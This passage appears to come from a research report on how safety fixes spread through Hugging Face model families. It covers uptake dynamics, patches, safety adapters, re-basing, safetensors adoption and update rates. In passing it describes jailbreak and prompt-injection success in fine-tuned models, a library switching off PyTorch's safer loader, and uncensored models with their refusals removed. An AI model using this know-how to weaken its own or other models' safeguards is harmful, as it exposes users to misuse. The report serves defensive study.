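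Timing matters even more when people need reinforcement. A hypothetical maintainer adopts a fix once she has seen two others do so, but she forgets each adoption after six weeks. If one contact adopts in week 1 and another in week 10, she never has both in mind at once, so she does not adopt. If both adopt in the week of a big release, when everyone is paying attention, she follows. She has the same number of ties in both cases. Nomadic communities could therefore help a fix that arrives with a new release and hinder one that comes out between releases.

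In an adaptive network, people's ties also respond to who has adopted, which can help or hinder adoption. Suppose a maintainer with a threshold of 40 per cent watches five forks, and one of them, or 20 per cent, has the fix. If three of the other forks shut down and she stops watching them, the share rises to 50 per cent and she adopts the fix, although no other fork has added it.

The opposite can happen in a forum. Suppose 30 of 100 members have moved to a corrected model and the rest are waiting to see 40 do it. If the 30 leave for the corrected model's own forum, the remaining 70 no longer see any adopters. People who switch models quickly are also the most likely to leave, so the old forum tends to lose the members whose example could have persuaded the others.

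When ties change over time, neither Kempe and colleagues' guarantee nor Watts's condition applies directly, and seeds chosen from last month's network may have lost their followers before the fix is ready. Seeding accounts that reappear across releases may be safer than seeding accounts that are only popular now.

### Replacement and conversion

New models also change uptake directly, without anyone influencing anyone. Consider an invented family of 1,000 derived models. The developer publishes a corrected parent, and 10 per cent of the existing forks are quickly re-based on it. Meanwhile people publish 40 new derived models a week. After w weeks, uptake among derived models is

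(100 + 40sw) / (1,000 + 40w)

where s is the share of new models that people build on the corrected parent.

| New models built on the corrected parent | Uptake after 25 weeks | Uptake after 50 weeks | Uncorrected models after 25 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 55% | 70% | 900 |
| Half | 30% | 37% | 1,400 |
| None | 5% | 3% | 1,900 |

If all the new models use the corrected parent, uptake reaches 55 per cent in 25 weeks without another existing fork changing, and most of that uptake comes from new models rather than re-based forks. If only half do, the developer could still reach 55 per cent, but 600 of the original 1,000 maintainers would have to re-base instead of 100. Changing which model newcomers start from is likely to be much easier than getting maintainers to re-base, because newcomers have no existing work to redo.

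Switching isn't automatic, though. Under Hugging Face's convention, the old weights stay available under the old name, so tutorials and scripts that use that name will still lead to them. Wei and colleagues found that developers mostly keep building on an older parent after a derivative of it appears, which also suggests that a developer should not count on everyone switching.

The example's initial growth rate of 4 per cent a week suits a young and popular family. FLUX.1-dev grew by just under 3 per cent of its March size each week, and derived models as a whole grew by about 1.4 per cent a week before deletions. Qwen's 151,448 derivatives were growing by roughly 0.9 per cent a week in 2026, based on Hugging Face figures of 180 to 210 new repositories a day quoted by Constellation Research. If the example had 14 new models a week instead of 40, uptake after 25 weeks would be 33 per cent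 if all of them used the corrected parent and 20 per cent if half did. In a family that has stopped growing, such as Qwen1.5-0.5B's, replacement would not increase uptake.

The age of a family therefore affects how best to spread a fix. Laufer and colleagues found that the ten largest connected groups of models grew along S-shaped curves, slowly at first, then fast, then levelling off. A fix that arrives before the fast growth can reach most of the family through new models, but one that arrives afterwards depends on persuading the maintainers of existing models to adopt it, and many of them no longer work on those models.

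Uptake of a fix can follow an S-shaped curve without a cascade. Textbooks associate these curves with contagion, but uptake will also follow one if new forks arrive in a wave and start from the current parent. To tell the two apart, an observer would have to separate forks that switched to the fix from forks that began with it.

Deleting uncorrected forks can also raise uptake. In Chen and colleagues' data, people deleted about one derived model for every four they added. If the example lost ten uncorrected forks a week, uptake after 25 weeks would be 63 per cent instead of 55, or 34 instead of 30. Some of this improvement would exist only on the hub, because deleting a model there doesn't remove the copies people have downloaded.

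Uptake of a fix can rise even as the number of uncorrected models grows. When half of the new models are built on the corrected parent, uptake rises from 10 to 30 per cent in 25 weeks, and the number of uncorrected models rises from 900 to 1,400. The new models don't help anyone still running one of the original 900.

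## What a safety fix is and how it can be applied to a derived model

How readily a maintainer adopts a safety fix depends partly on the work involved. Re-basing a fork can take days, while replacing a settings file takes minutes. Developers can ship at least five kinds of fix, and different people have to do the work for each.

| Fix | What the developer ships | Who must act | Main cost to them | What can go wrong |
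|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement release | A new set of weights | The fork's maintainer, then repackagers and users | Rebuilding and retesting the fork | The fork loses some of its skills or does not inherit the fix |
| Add-on patch | A small file of extra numbers | Whoever runs or repackages the model | Loading and testing the patch | The model refuses harmless requests or becomes less capable |
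| Corrected template or configuration | A small text file | Everyone who keeps a copy of that file | A few minutes and a quick test | A fork trained with the old settings works less well |
| Safer file format | The same weights in another kind of file | Whoever publishes the files | Converting and uploading them again | Old software cannot open the new files |
| Separate filter | A second model or program that checks requests and answers | Whoever runs the model | Extra computing for every request | The filter blocks harmless requests, or users switch it off |

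### Fixes that leave the weights alone

A safer file format protects the computer that loads a model. Many older model files use pickle, Python's standard format for saving data, and a pickle file can contain code that runs as soon as someone loads it. Safetensors, a newer format, holds only the weights and their labels. Converting a file to Safetensors leaves every weight unchanged, so a fork behaves as before. Its maintainer therefore has little to test, but a model that gave dangerous advice before conversion will still give it.

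A chat template specifies how software should arrange a conversation for the model, with markers for the start and end of each turn. Developers train refusals on conversations in this layout, so a faulty template can weaken those refusals. Chen and colleagues found that 105 of 311 popular text models that use a template did not supply one. Maintainers of forks usually upload their own copy of the template, and the files that repackagers make for programs such as Ollama often contain another. Correcting the parent's template does not change these copies.

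A developer can also change a model's configuration by adding a standing instruction to behave safely. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, tested this on three models that were too willing to comply with harmful requests. The instruction cut the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer from 68 to 28 per cent for a Llama model, from 68 to 40 per cent for a Gemma model, and from 70 to 57 per cent for a Mistral model. But three kinds of jailbreak, meaning prompts designed to get around refusals, still succeeded every time. Such an instruction may stop some casual misuse, but it is a weak defence against deliberate jailbreaking.

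A separate filter, such as Meta's Llama Guard, checks the user's request, the model's answer or both, and blocks what it classifies as unsafe. The same filter can work with many models, so an operator can install or update it without waiting for a fork's maintainer. A filter on a company's server covers every user, but the owner of a personal laptop has to install one, set aside memory for it and leave it switched on.

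### A patch made of fifty learned tokens

The main proposal in *Patching LLMs Like Software* is a safety policy patch, which changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers before processing it. The patch is 50 extra lists that software places before the lists for the user's text. They act like an instruction, but they need not correspond to real words because training sets their numbers directly.

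For Llama-2-7B, each list has 4,096 numbers, so the patch contains about 205,000 numbers, equal to 0.003 per cent of the model's parameter count. The patch file is 4.71 MB, compared with about 13 GB for a full replacement.

Training has two stages, and the model's own weights stay frozen in both. In the first, the patch starts from the numbers that represent a plain safety instruction and learns to reproduce the answers of a safer reference model. In the second, it trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, which makes the reference model's answer more likely and the original model's less likely. Arif and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear difference in safety. The first stage alone left the model nearly as toxic as before, and the second alone made its writing much less fluent. Both stages together took about 1.7 hours of graphics-processor time, compared with 96 hours for training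 the reference model.

In one test, the researchers used prompts that tend to draw out toxic text and sampled 25 responses to each. The share of prompts with at least one toxic response fell from 99 to 12.5 per cent for Llama-2-7B, from 98 to 46 per cent for Llama-3-8B, and from 97 to 12.5 per cent for Aya-23-8B. A second patch, trained to refuse harmful requests, cut unsafe answers to zero on the three models where the plain instruction had only partly worked. It also stopped the three kinds of jailbreak.

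That zero should be read with caution, because a model that refused everything would also achieve it. Arif and colleagues judged the refusal patch by unsafe answers and fluency, neither of which would show whether the model refused harmless requests. They did test whether the toxicity patch damaged general knowledge. Scores on a broad knowledge test barely changed for the two Llama models, but Aya's fell from 49.4 to 44.0 per cent.

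Patches do not combine well. In another experiment on Llama-2-7B, the toxicity patch alone reduced the share of prompts with a toxic response from 100 to 43 per cent. Averaging it with a patch for gender bias brought the share back to 100 per cent, and loading the two one after the other gave 83 per cent. The best combined result, 58 per cent, came from training a single patch on toxicity and then on bias, with some toxicity examples mixed back in. A developer who releases one patch and later another would therefore probably need to train a combined version, even though the paper's abstract describes the patches as composable.

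The bigger difficulty for derived models is that Arif and colleagues trained a new patch for each model. Each patch took 1.7 hours of graphics-processor time, so patching 1,000 forks would take 1,700 hours. A developer could train one patch on the parent and offer it to every fork, but the experiments do not show whether it would work on fine-tuned children. Some users could not load such a patch anyway, because their software accepts only text input.

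### One adapter for a whole family

In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi make a single patch from a parent model trained to refuse harmful requests, then attach it to many models derived from that parent. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the parent and record the numbers inside each layer at the end of every prompt. Subtracting the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones gives a direction in each layer that tends to separate the two kinds of prompt. The adapter then strengthens the part of each layer's output along this direction, by 20 per cent in small models and 40 per cent in larger ones.

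None of this requires training. For models with one to two billion parameters, finding the directions takes a minute or two on a single graphics processor. An operator can load the result like any other adapter and remove it if it causes trouble.

Han and Takahashi tested the adapter on public fine-tunes from four model families. They used 15 benchmarks with 12,538 prompts, about 40 per cent for scoring and the rest for finding the directions. They scored each model from 0 to 100 on safety, resistance to misuse in cyberattacks, willingness to answer harmless requests, and general ability. The table gives the average changes in points for the version of the adapter used for their main results.

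| Parent | Children tested | Safety lost in fine-tuning | Safety gained from the adapter | Share of lost safety recovered | Willingness to answer harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 173% | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | None | 3.5 | Does not apply | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | None | 1.3 | Does not apply | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | 2.3 | 5.6 | Over 200% | −7.6 | −2.5 |

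A figure above 100 per cent means that the patched children were safer on average than the parent. In two families, fine-tuning had not reduced average safety, so there was no loss to recover. Across all four scores, the adapter recovered 55 per cent of the loss from fine-tuning in the small Llama children, 36 per cent in the small Qwen children and 10 per cent in the larger Llama children. The largest Qwen children ended up slightly worse overall, because they refused more harmless requests and lost some general ability.

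Results from the small models may understate the damage to general ability. The parent Llama-3.2-1B scored only 16.9 out of 100 on that measure, so the models derived from it had little ability to lose.

The averages also don't show that the adapter made some children worse. Three of the eight small Llama children lost 1.1 to 2.0 points overall. For one of them, Vikhr-Instruct, using everyday instructions as the harmless examples turned a loss of 1.8 points into a gain of 0.5. The same change helped a Qwen child overall but cut its safety gain from 4.6 points to 1.6. An operator can attach the adapter in moments but still has to test whether it suits a particular fork, which Han and Takahashi recommend doing before any high-stakes release.

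Their scores are approximate. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, and all three agreed on only 22 per cent of items. In the small families, relying on a single judge could turn a measured safety gain into a measured loss. The scoring prompts came from the same benchmarks as the prompts used to find the directions, so the results provide little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of request. The study also did not test jailbreaks that an attacker refines against the patched model.

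Han and Takahashi compared their adapter with two earlier methods on the small Llama children. RESTA, which adds a safety-related change to the model's weights, raised safety by 5.9 points and slightly increased willingness to answer harmless requests, and its overall gain matched the adapter's. SafetyLock, which adjusts the numbers inside the model as it runs, raised safety by 5.8 points but cut willingness to answer harmless requests by 13.8 points. All three methods reuse one correction across a family, but an operator who looked only at safety scores would miss how differently the corrected models handle harmless requests.

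Other designs need more work for each child or parent. *SafeGene* (2026) proposes an adapter that children of one parent can share after light recalibration for each child. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) describes a program that converts an existing adapter into a safer one but needs separate training for each parent. A repackager could use the method in *Q-realign* (2026) to restore safety while quantizing a model.

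Using a patch made for a model family also depends on knowing which family a fork belongs to. Uploaders often don't name the parent model, so an operator may not know which adapter to load.

### Moving a fork onto a corrected parent

If the developer ships a replacement release instead of a patch, each fork needs re-basing. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tested a shortcut that replaces the training run with arithmetic:

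new child = new parent + (old child − old parent)

The part in brackets is everything that fine-tuning changed. If a weight was 0.50 in the old parent, 0.53 in the child and 0.48 in the new parent, the new child gets 0.51. The two parents need the same architecture, so that every weight in one has a counterpart in the other.

The legal-software company from the earlier example could re-base its contract model this way without finding its training data or paying for another training run. If the old parent, the old child and the new parent are all public, and their licences allow it, anyone else could do the same. A fork could then receive a fix long after its maintainer had lost interest.

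Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3.0 on three languages and moved the changes to Llama 3.1. In Turkish, the re-based model scored 43.2 per cent on a test of general knowledge, the same as the original fine-tune, while Llama 3.1 alone scored 27.7. In Malagasy, the re-based model beat both the original fine-tune and Llama 3.1. Moving the changes did not help in Sinhala, because Llama 3.1 was already better than the original fine-tune.

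The method works best when the two parents are similar. Lin and colleagues also treated five training checkpoints of OLMo 2 as successive versions of a model and fine-tuned each on mathematics. When they moved the fine-tuning changes from the fourth checkpoint to the fifth, the result scored 77.1 per cent on school maths problems, slightly better than fine-tuning the fifth directly. Moving the changes from the first checkpoint to the fifth gave 19.6 per cent, far below the 65.5 per cent that the fifth scored without any fine-tuning. A correction made with a little extra training probably leaves the parent similar enough for the method to work, but a new generation of the model may differ too much.

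The version of the parent that the child came from also matters. Developers often publish both a pre-trained model, which has learned from large amounts of text, and a chat model, which they have trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Lin and colleagues added Llama 3.0's chat training to the pre-trained Llama 3.1. The result lacked the improvements in Llama 3.1's own chat training. It scored 29.9 per cent on a hard maths test, close to the 28.8 of Llama 3.0's chat model and far below the 50.3 of Llama 3.1's.

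A safety fix in the chat training could be lost in the same way. To pick it up, a maintainer would need to subtract the old chat model from the fork and add the difference to the corrected chat model. But that difference would include any loss of safety from the fork's own training, as well as the fork's skill with contracts. Lin and colleagues tested knowledge, reasoning, maths and instruction-following, but not safety.

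Adapters are easier to move to a new parent because they are already separate from the old one, but they may not work there. Gu, Fu and colleagues trained adapters on Qwen2-7B and loaded them onto Qwen2.5-7B (*Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates*, 2025). The average score on eight commonsense tests fell from 84.1 to 69.1 per cent, and on one of the tests from 73.1 to 18.1. A maths adapter's score on school problems fell from 81 to 40 per cent. But a code adapter did better on the new parent than on the old one, so a maintainer cannot tell in advance which adapters will fail.

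Gu and colleagues propose a training method, Trans-PEFT, that makes adapters easier to move to a new version of the parent. During training, it randomly switches off parts of the parent's feed-forward layers, where models appear to store much of their knowledge. The adapter then relies more on the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another and seem to change less between versions. An adapter trained this way and moved to the new parent averaged 84.3 per cent on commonsense tests, compared with 85.1 for one trained on the new parent from the start. The maths scores were 84.6 and 84.9.

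Trans-PEFT requires no extra computation, but a maintainer has to use it when first training the adapter, so it cannot help the adapters already on the hubs. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Gu and colleagues tested safety. If both methods work as hoped, a maintainer with a Trans-PEFT adapter could move to a corrected parent with almost no work, while one with a full fine-tune would need to do some arithmetic and testing. A maintainer whose fork differs too much from the new parent would have to train again. These differences in effort would probably give the maintainers different thresholds.

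### Why a child may not inherit the fix

A re-based fork may still behave differently from its corrected parent. Chen and colleagues tested 75 popular fine-tuned models and their parents on jailbreaks and on prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a text divert the model from its task. The table shows the percentage-point change in attack success rate from parent to fine-tuned model.

| How the child was made | Parent–child pairs | Median change, jailbreaks | Median change, prompt injection |
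|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 19 | −3 | +22 |
| Adapter or similar | 16 | −4 | 0 |
| Other or unclear | 40 | −2 | +11 |

After full fine-tuning, derived models were typically much easier to divert with hidden instructions. The effect on jailbreaks was inconsistent, ranging from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 36. Adapters usually changed little, and Chen and colleagues recommend them when safety matters most.

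Sixteen pairs are too few to support that recommendation for every parent. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025), the effect of adapters and similar methods depended on both the method and the parent. Gemma models became less safe in all 11 hazard categories, while Llama models held up best. Chen and colleagues also compared existing models rather than tracking a known fix from parent to child. Their results show how much safety can change between parent and child, but they are only indirect evidence of how often a particular fix would survive.

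Children of the same parent can also differ widely. Before Han and Takahashi applied their adapter, one small Llama child scored 14 points below its parent on safety and another scored 6 points above. A Qwen child scored 18 points above its parent on safety but 30 points below it on answering harmless requests, so it may simply have been refusing more requests of all kinds.

Some forks are built on pre-trained models that never learned to refuse. *You Snooze, You Lose* trained adapters for specialist subjects on seven such models. Attackers succeeded 69.8 per cent of the time, compared with 1.4 per cent when the training data included safety examples. Improving refusals in the family's chat model does not help these forks, so their maintainers would have to add safety training or a patch of their own.

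Quantization looks less disruptive, but the evidence comes from only four parents. Chen and colleagues compared each with copies stored at 8, 4 and 2 bits per weight. The 8-bit and 4-bit copies mostly kept the parent's level of risk. At 2 bits, jailbreaks and prompt injections often succeeded much less, especially in two very small models. (In their introduction, Chen and colleagues state that jailbreaks rise at 2 bits, which contradicts these results.) The lower success rates may reflect damage rather than improved safety, since such heavy compression can leave a model unable to follow any instructions, harmful or not. The same small models also made up more false information.

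Chen and colleagues found that merged models tend to resemble their best or worst parent, but they studied only eight merges. In two, the merged model's tendency to make things up was close to the better parent's, and in another it almost matched the worst parent's.

Merging can also weaken a fix even when neither parent is faulty. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blended chat versions of Gemma and Qwen with their pre-trained versions. As the pre-trained share grew, scores on a test of toxic writing fell towards those of the pre-trained model. The paper argues that this creates no new risk for the public, because anyone can already download the pre-trained model. That is reasonable for someone who wants a less restricted model, but a user who chose the merge because its model card listed a corrected parent may unknowingly get a weakened fix.

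## How often fixes are taken up

Researchers have measured uptake most thoroughly for one of the easiest fixes: replacing pickle files, which can run hidden code when loaded, with safetensors files, which cannot. PyTorch, the most popular software for building models, traditionally saves them as pickle files. Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 and soon added an online conversion tool. Anyone can give the tool the address of a public repository that holds a model saved with PyTorch. The tool makes a safetensors copy and opens a pull request, a proposed change that the repository's owner can accept, close or ignore. The owner only needs to check the new file and accept it.

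### Converting old models

Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) collected 43,596 of these conversion requests, covering 35,094 repositories, for *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*. Owners had accepted 13.9 per cent and left 83.5 per cent open. Some repositories received more than one request, so the share of repositories that accepted a conversion could be as high as about 17 per cent.

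Casey and colleagues read the open requests as a sign of hesitation or distrust. Some probably are, but an unread request looks the same as one the owner has decided against. The request may come from a stranger, and the owner may have stopped checking the repository years ago. Requests from Hugging Face's own staff were accepted 93 per cent of the time, probably because the staff often controlled the repositories too.

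The acceptance rate rose from 12.7 per cent in 2023 to 30.6 per cent in 2024. Owners may have come to trust the format, but the requests may also have changed. The overall rate is very close to the 2023 rate, so few of the requests can date from 2024. A larger share of those few may have come from owners converting their own models.

Casey and colleagues also traced adoption over time in 1,032 repositories created before safetensors existed. One person, who had also worked on the format, made the first three changes that added safetensors files, all within six days of the format's release. Adoption picked up in 2023, mostly through the conversion tool. Of the 418 changes that added safetensors files by August 2024, only about 18 were made without the tool, most of them after November 2023. Owners accepted 131 conversions, nearly a third of the total, on 27 March 2024 alone. PyTorch's older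 format was still the most common in 2024.

Casey and colleagues could not establish what caused the spike, but they suggest that it followed a repair to the conversion tool. A month earlier, the security company HiddenLayer had shown that an attacker could hijack the tool, because it had to load the unsafe files to convert them.

By August 2024, about 400 of the 1,032 repositories, or 39 per cent, had accepted a conversion. That is more than twice the rate among all requests, but the sample includes only repositories modified in 2024, and accepting a conversion counts as a modification. If the 131 conversions in March were each in a different repository that nobody had otherwise modified that year, the share without them would be about 30 per cent. The sample also leaves out every repository whose owner had already lost interest, which are the hardest to fix.

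Of the owners who accepted a conversion, 98.7 per cent kept the old file as well. This avoids breaking older software but leaves the unsafe format available. If an owner later updates only one of the files, users get different models depending on which file their software loads.

Evidence about owners' reasons is limited because only 27 of the requests had at least two comments from people. In these, the main concern was whether the converted file worked. Some owners reported files that crashed on loading or gave worse results, and one said that a converted model behaved like the ordinary version instead of the refined one. Conversion should not change how a model behaves, so these complaints suggest faults in the conversion or in the software that loads the file. Models that use the same weights in two places are a known difficulty because the two formats handle those weights differently.

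When one developer asked what the format was for, Hugging Face staff warned about what an attacker could do with a pickle file, while another developer said the real attraction was faster loading. The owner of a harmless model gains little safety from converting it, since she already knows the file is safe. The safety benefit goes mostly to strangers who cannot tell whether the file is safe. A fix that protected other people but offered no extra speed might be adopted less often.

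If maintainers accepted 13.9 per cent of fixes of every kind, a fix that had to pass through two maintainers in a row would reach about 2 per cent of the models at the end of the chain.

### New models that start with the safer format

Published accounts of how widely safetensors is used differ. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) cites an earlier estimate that only 6.6 per cent of models had adopted it. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes it as the default format for distributing models on the hub. Both could be true, because a default applies to new models and doesn't change old ones.

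Two studies of popular repositories help to distinguish older repositories from newer ones. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) took ten snapshots between January 2023 and March 2025 that included models of every age. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked only at repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Both used a cut-off of about 1,000 downloads a month.

| Study | Repositories | What they contained |
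|---|---|---|
| Casey and colleagues | 1,032 created before September 2022 and modified in 2024 | About 39% had accepted a safetensors conversion |
| Kellas and colleagues | 16,661 popular ones of any age, March 2025 | 44.9% held pickle files, and 21% held only pickle |
| Qin and colleagues | 10,023 popular ones created from July 2025 to June 2026 | 9.3% held pickle files |

Pickle was much rarer in the new repositories than in the mixed group. Kellas and colleagues identified pickle files by name, while Qin and colleagues also checked many of the files themselves. This small difference in method can hardly explain the gap, because only 580 of the 10,125 files that Qin and colleagues suspected of being pickle turned out not to be.

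The other 90.7 per cent of new repositories may not all have used safetensors. Many popular repositories hold quantized copies in GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers that, like safetensors, contains no executable code. Some of the decline in pickle may therefore come from more people repackaging models, rather than from people choosing a format for its safety.

In March 2025, repositories that contained the older pickle files were receiving more than 2.1 billion downloads a month, and Kellas and colleagues found that the number was still rising. About 1.7 billion of those downloads went to repositories that also offered safetensors. More than 400 million went to repositories with only pickle files, where users had no safer file to choose. The count covers whole repositories, so it does not show which file people loaded. Some programs choose the safetensors file when both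 are present, so an owner who accepts a conversion protects users of those programs even if she never deletes the pickle file.

Fine-tuned models can still contain pickle files even when the parent model uses a safer format. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tunes of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 with an extra pickle file of training settings. The parent models' developers had released the weights as safetensors, but the people who fine-tuned them had added the unsafe format back, perhaps without noticing.

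### How often anyone updates a model

A change of file format is a special case because Hugging Face promoted it and built a tool for it. Chen and colleagues counted updates of every kind over 17 weeks in the spring and early summer of 2025. They treated a model as updated if, after the first upload, someone had changed more than its documentation and given the change a title that included a word such as "update", "checkpoint" or "fix". Only 8.0 per cent of models met this test.

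The 8 per cent figure covers only 17 weeks, so it understates how many models ever get an update. But even if a different 8 per cent were updated every 17 weeks, only about a quarter would get an update in a year. The true share is probably lower, because some models are updated repeatedly and others never are.

The rates below are the number of updated models of each kind divided by the total in Chen and colleagues' June 2025 snapshot. Some models are both parents and derived models, so they count in both rows.

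| Kind of model | Total | Updated in 17 weeks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 49,648 | 13,666 | 27.5% |
| All derived models | 540,838 | 37,685 | 7.0% |
| Fine-tunes and adapters | 427,475 | 30,872 | 7.2% |
| Quantized copies | 100,564 | 5,704 | 5.7% |
| Merges | 12,799 | 1,109 | 8.7% |
| Models with no recorded parent or child | 1,251,376 | 99,168 | 7.9% |

Parents were about four times as likely to change as derived models, and quantized copies changed least. If copies usually followed their parents, the rates should be closer together. Part of the gap may arise because repackagers who convert a corrected model may put it in a new repository, which this method would not count as an update to the old one. The method also counts a small edit to a settings file the same as a complete new set of weights. The 7 per cent therefore measures how often people update derived models in place,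 and the share that received a safety fix could be far smaller.

Hugging Face provides a field for announcing a newer version of a model, but people who published one seldom used it. Chen and colleagues found it in use on 1,899 model cards, about 0.1 per cent of the total. In a threshold model, a maintainer willing to adopt every fix at once would have a threshold of zero and adopt in the first round, but in practice she might never learn that a fix exists.

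### When developers do not update their own copies

Fixes can fail to spread even within a single project. Many developers keep their training code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and publish the resulting models on Hugging Face. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025), in *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models*, compared the two sites for 325 projects with a total of 904 models, each downloaded more than 10,000 times.

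Among projects that started on GitHub, activity on Hugging Face followed an average of 16 days later. The best-coordinated projects took less than a day, but they made up only 2.5 per cent of the total. In two groups of projects whose periods of activity on the two sites never overlapped, the average delays were 109 and 127 days. Older projects took 24 days, compared with 9 for younger ones.

These delays are a lower limit on how long a particular fix takes. Ajibode and colleagues measured when activity appeared on the second site, without checking whether it was the same change. If a developer fixed the training code on Monday and a typo on the model card on Wednesday, the measured delay would be two days, even if the code fix never reached the model.

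On 12 March 2020, the developers of AraBERT, an Arabic language model, corrected a setting on GitHub that controlled how long the model trained. A new weights file appeared on Hugging Face 117 days later, on 7 July, but nothing there stated whether it included the correction. Anyone who downloaded the model in between got weights that may have come from the faulty setting.

Ajibode and colleagues also read 80 changes that developers made on GitHub while the corresponding Hugging Face repositories had been inactive for at least three months. Most did not need copying to Hugging Face because they only reorganised code or edited documentation. Others looked more serious, including repairs to tokenizers, the components that split text into the pieces a model reads. A tokenizer's settings often include the chat template, so these repairs are similar to the template corrections that a developer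 might publish as a safety fix.

Some of the examples are debatable. Two came from FastChat, a program that runs models from many developers. One fixed how FastChat handled ChatGLM2, another group's model, so FastChat's developers may have had nothing of their own to update on Hugging Face. AraBERT is a clearer case of delay.

The developers in these projects already had the fix and often controlled both copies, so waiting for others to adopt first can explain little of the delay. Ajibode and colleagues found no sign that the projects carried changes over automatically, so somebody had to remember to do it. The researchers recommend software that rebuilds the published model whenever the relevant code changes.

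### Whether people start building on the newer model

A fix can also spread if people who make new models start from the corrected parent. Wei and colleagues devised a measure of something similar, the Model Disruption Index. For each derived model that has children of its own, it compares how many people build on that model and how many go on building on its parent. In the 90 days after the model appears, let

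- X be the number of new models built on it but not on its parent,
- Y be the number built on both, as in a merge,
- Z be the number built on its parent but not on it.

The index is then

MDI = (X − Z) / (X + Y + Z)

with a tiny constant added to the bottom to avoid dividing by zero. A score of 1 means that every new model was built on the newer model alone, and −1 means that every one was built on the parent alone. In Wei and colleagues' example, three new models build on the newer one, one builds on both and two build on the parent. The score is (3 − 2) / 6, or about 0.17, a slight shift towards the newer model.

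Across 29,286 models, the average score was −0.53. For a model with no merges to count, that means about three new models were built on it for every ten built on its parent. The most common score was close to −1, so the typical model scored lower than the average. Among models with one to ten billion parameters, the median was −0.93, or roughly one new model for every 26 built on the parent. Larger models had a somewhat higher median of −0.80.

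Most of these models were never meant to replace their parents, so this is not necessarily bad news for corrected releases. Suppose four people build on the legal-software company's contract model in its first 90 days, while 200 others build on the general chat model it came from. The contract model would score −0.96 even if it were a great success with lawyers, because someone making a medical chatbot has no reason to start from a model trained on contracts. A corrected chat model would do the same job as the old one, so many more people would have reason to switch.

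The index can also miss corrected releases. Wei and colleagues note that a new generation such as Qwen3 often does not list the previous one as its parent. A corrected release published in the same way would have no recorded parent and therefore no score. If it did list one, the score would cover only new models. For example, if 60 people built on the corrected release in 90 days and 30 on the faulty one, the score would be a favorable 0.33 whether developers had re-based all the existing forks or none of them.

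Scores moved closer to −1 as Wei and colleagues lengthened the period from 30 to 180 days. People seem to try a new derivative soon after it appears and then go back to building on the parent. If builders treated a corrected release the same way, a developer would need to keep directing people to it for months after the announcement.

The index would be more informative about safety fixes if researchers calculated it only for releases meant as replacements. They could start with the 1,899 model cards that point to a newer version. For each pair of old and new versions, they could count the new models built on each, then separately check how many existing forks had moved to the new version.

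### Peer influence, defaults and automation

None of these studies was designed to test whether maintainers influence one another. Casey and colleagues report when owners accepted conversions, but not which other maintainers those owners knew or watched. A slow start in 2022 followed by faster growth in 2023 could come from a threshold cascade or from more people gradually hearing about a new tool.

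The available evidence favours the tool as the explanation for the conversions. Accepted requests from the tool made up 95.7 per cent of the changes that added safetensors files to the older repositories. The 131 conversions on one day in March 2024 are also hard to explain as a cascade, because so many owners are unlikely to have noticed and copied one another within hours. It is more likely that they had a common trigger or that a few people controlled many of the repositories.

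The discussions contain hints of peer influence. One developer expected the industry to follow the move to safetensors, and people who think that way may adopt a format early to avoid being left behind. But in the 27 conversations about particular requests, the main concern was whether the file worked. Maintainers could learn something about that from another maintainer's success, but only if the models were similar. An automatic check that the old and new files give the same results would test it directly.

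A repository can hold both safetensors and pickle files. An owner who adds a safetensors file therefore loses no users who still depend on pickle, and has no need to wait for others to switch. Nearly every owner kept the old file, which suggests that they took advantage of this. Keeping both formats removes much of the reason for a threshold like the one in Morris's coordination game, in which people gain by matching their neighbours. However, it also keeps the unsafe files in circulation.

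A better test of peer influence would compare owners who received the same kind of request in the same month. If owners were more likely to accept a conversion when one collaborator had recently accepted one, and more likely still when two or three had, that would be evidence of reinforcement. Researchers would still need to rule out the possibility that one person accepted requests for the whole group, or that all the collaborators read the same announcement.

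PyTorch's developers created a restricted loader that blocks dangerous code in pickle files, and made it the default from version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues tested this loader on 84 malicious models, and it blocked all of them. They also examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and found nothing that the loader would block in about 85 per cent of them. People who update PyTorch can therefore load most of these models more safely, even if the owners never convert the files.

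The remaining 15 per cent of repositories, which received 79.6 million downloads a month, contain models that need functions the loader does not allow. Some developers of specialist software responded by switching the protection off. Flair, a library for analysing text, does this so that its users can load their existing models. One of those models had more than a million downloads, and Kellas and colleagues confirmed that it was harmless. But the protection would also be off if a user loaded a malicious model through Flair, so the library's developers can undo the safer default for everyone who uses it.

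## How safety-removal edits spread

People also edit models to weaken or remove the refusals that developers trained into them. These edited models spread through the same hubs as safety fixes. Uploaders usually advertise the change, which makes these models easier to find and count than corrected forks.

The most recent detailed count is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The company searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and collected everything from 15 prolific accounts. This produced 17,727 candidates. A language model rejected 30 per cent of them as irrelevant and classified 3,471 as original altered models, 8,164 as repackaged copies of altered models, 547 as merges and 178 as datasets.

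*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) report earlier counts made using different methods.

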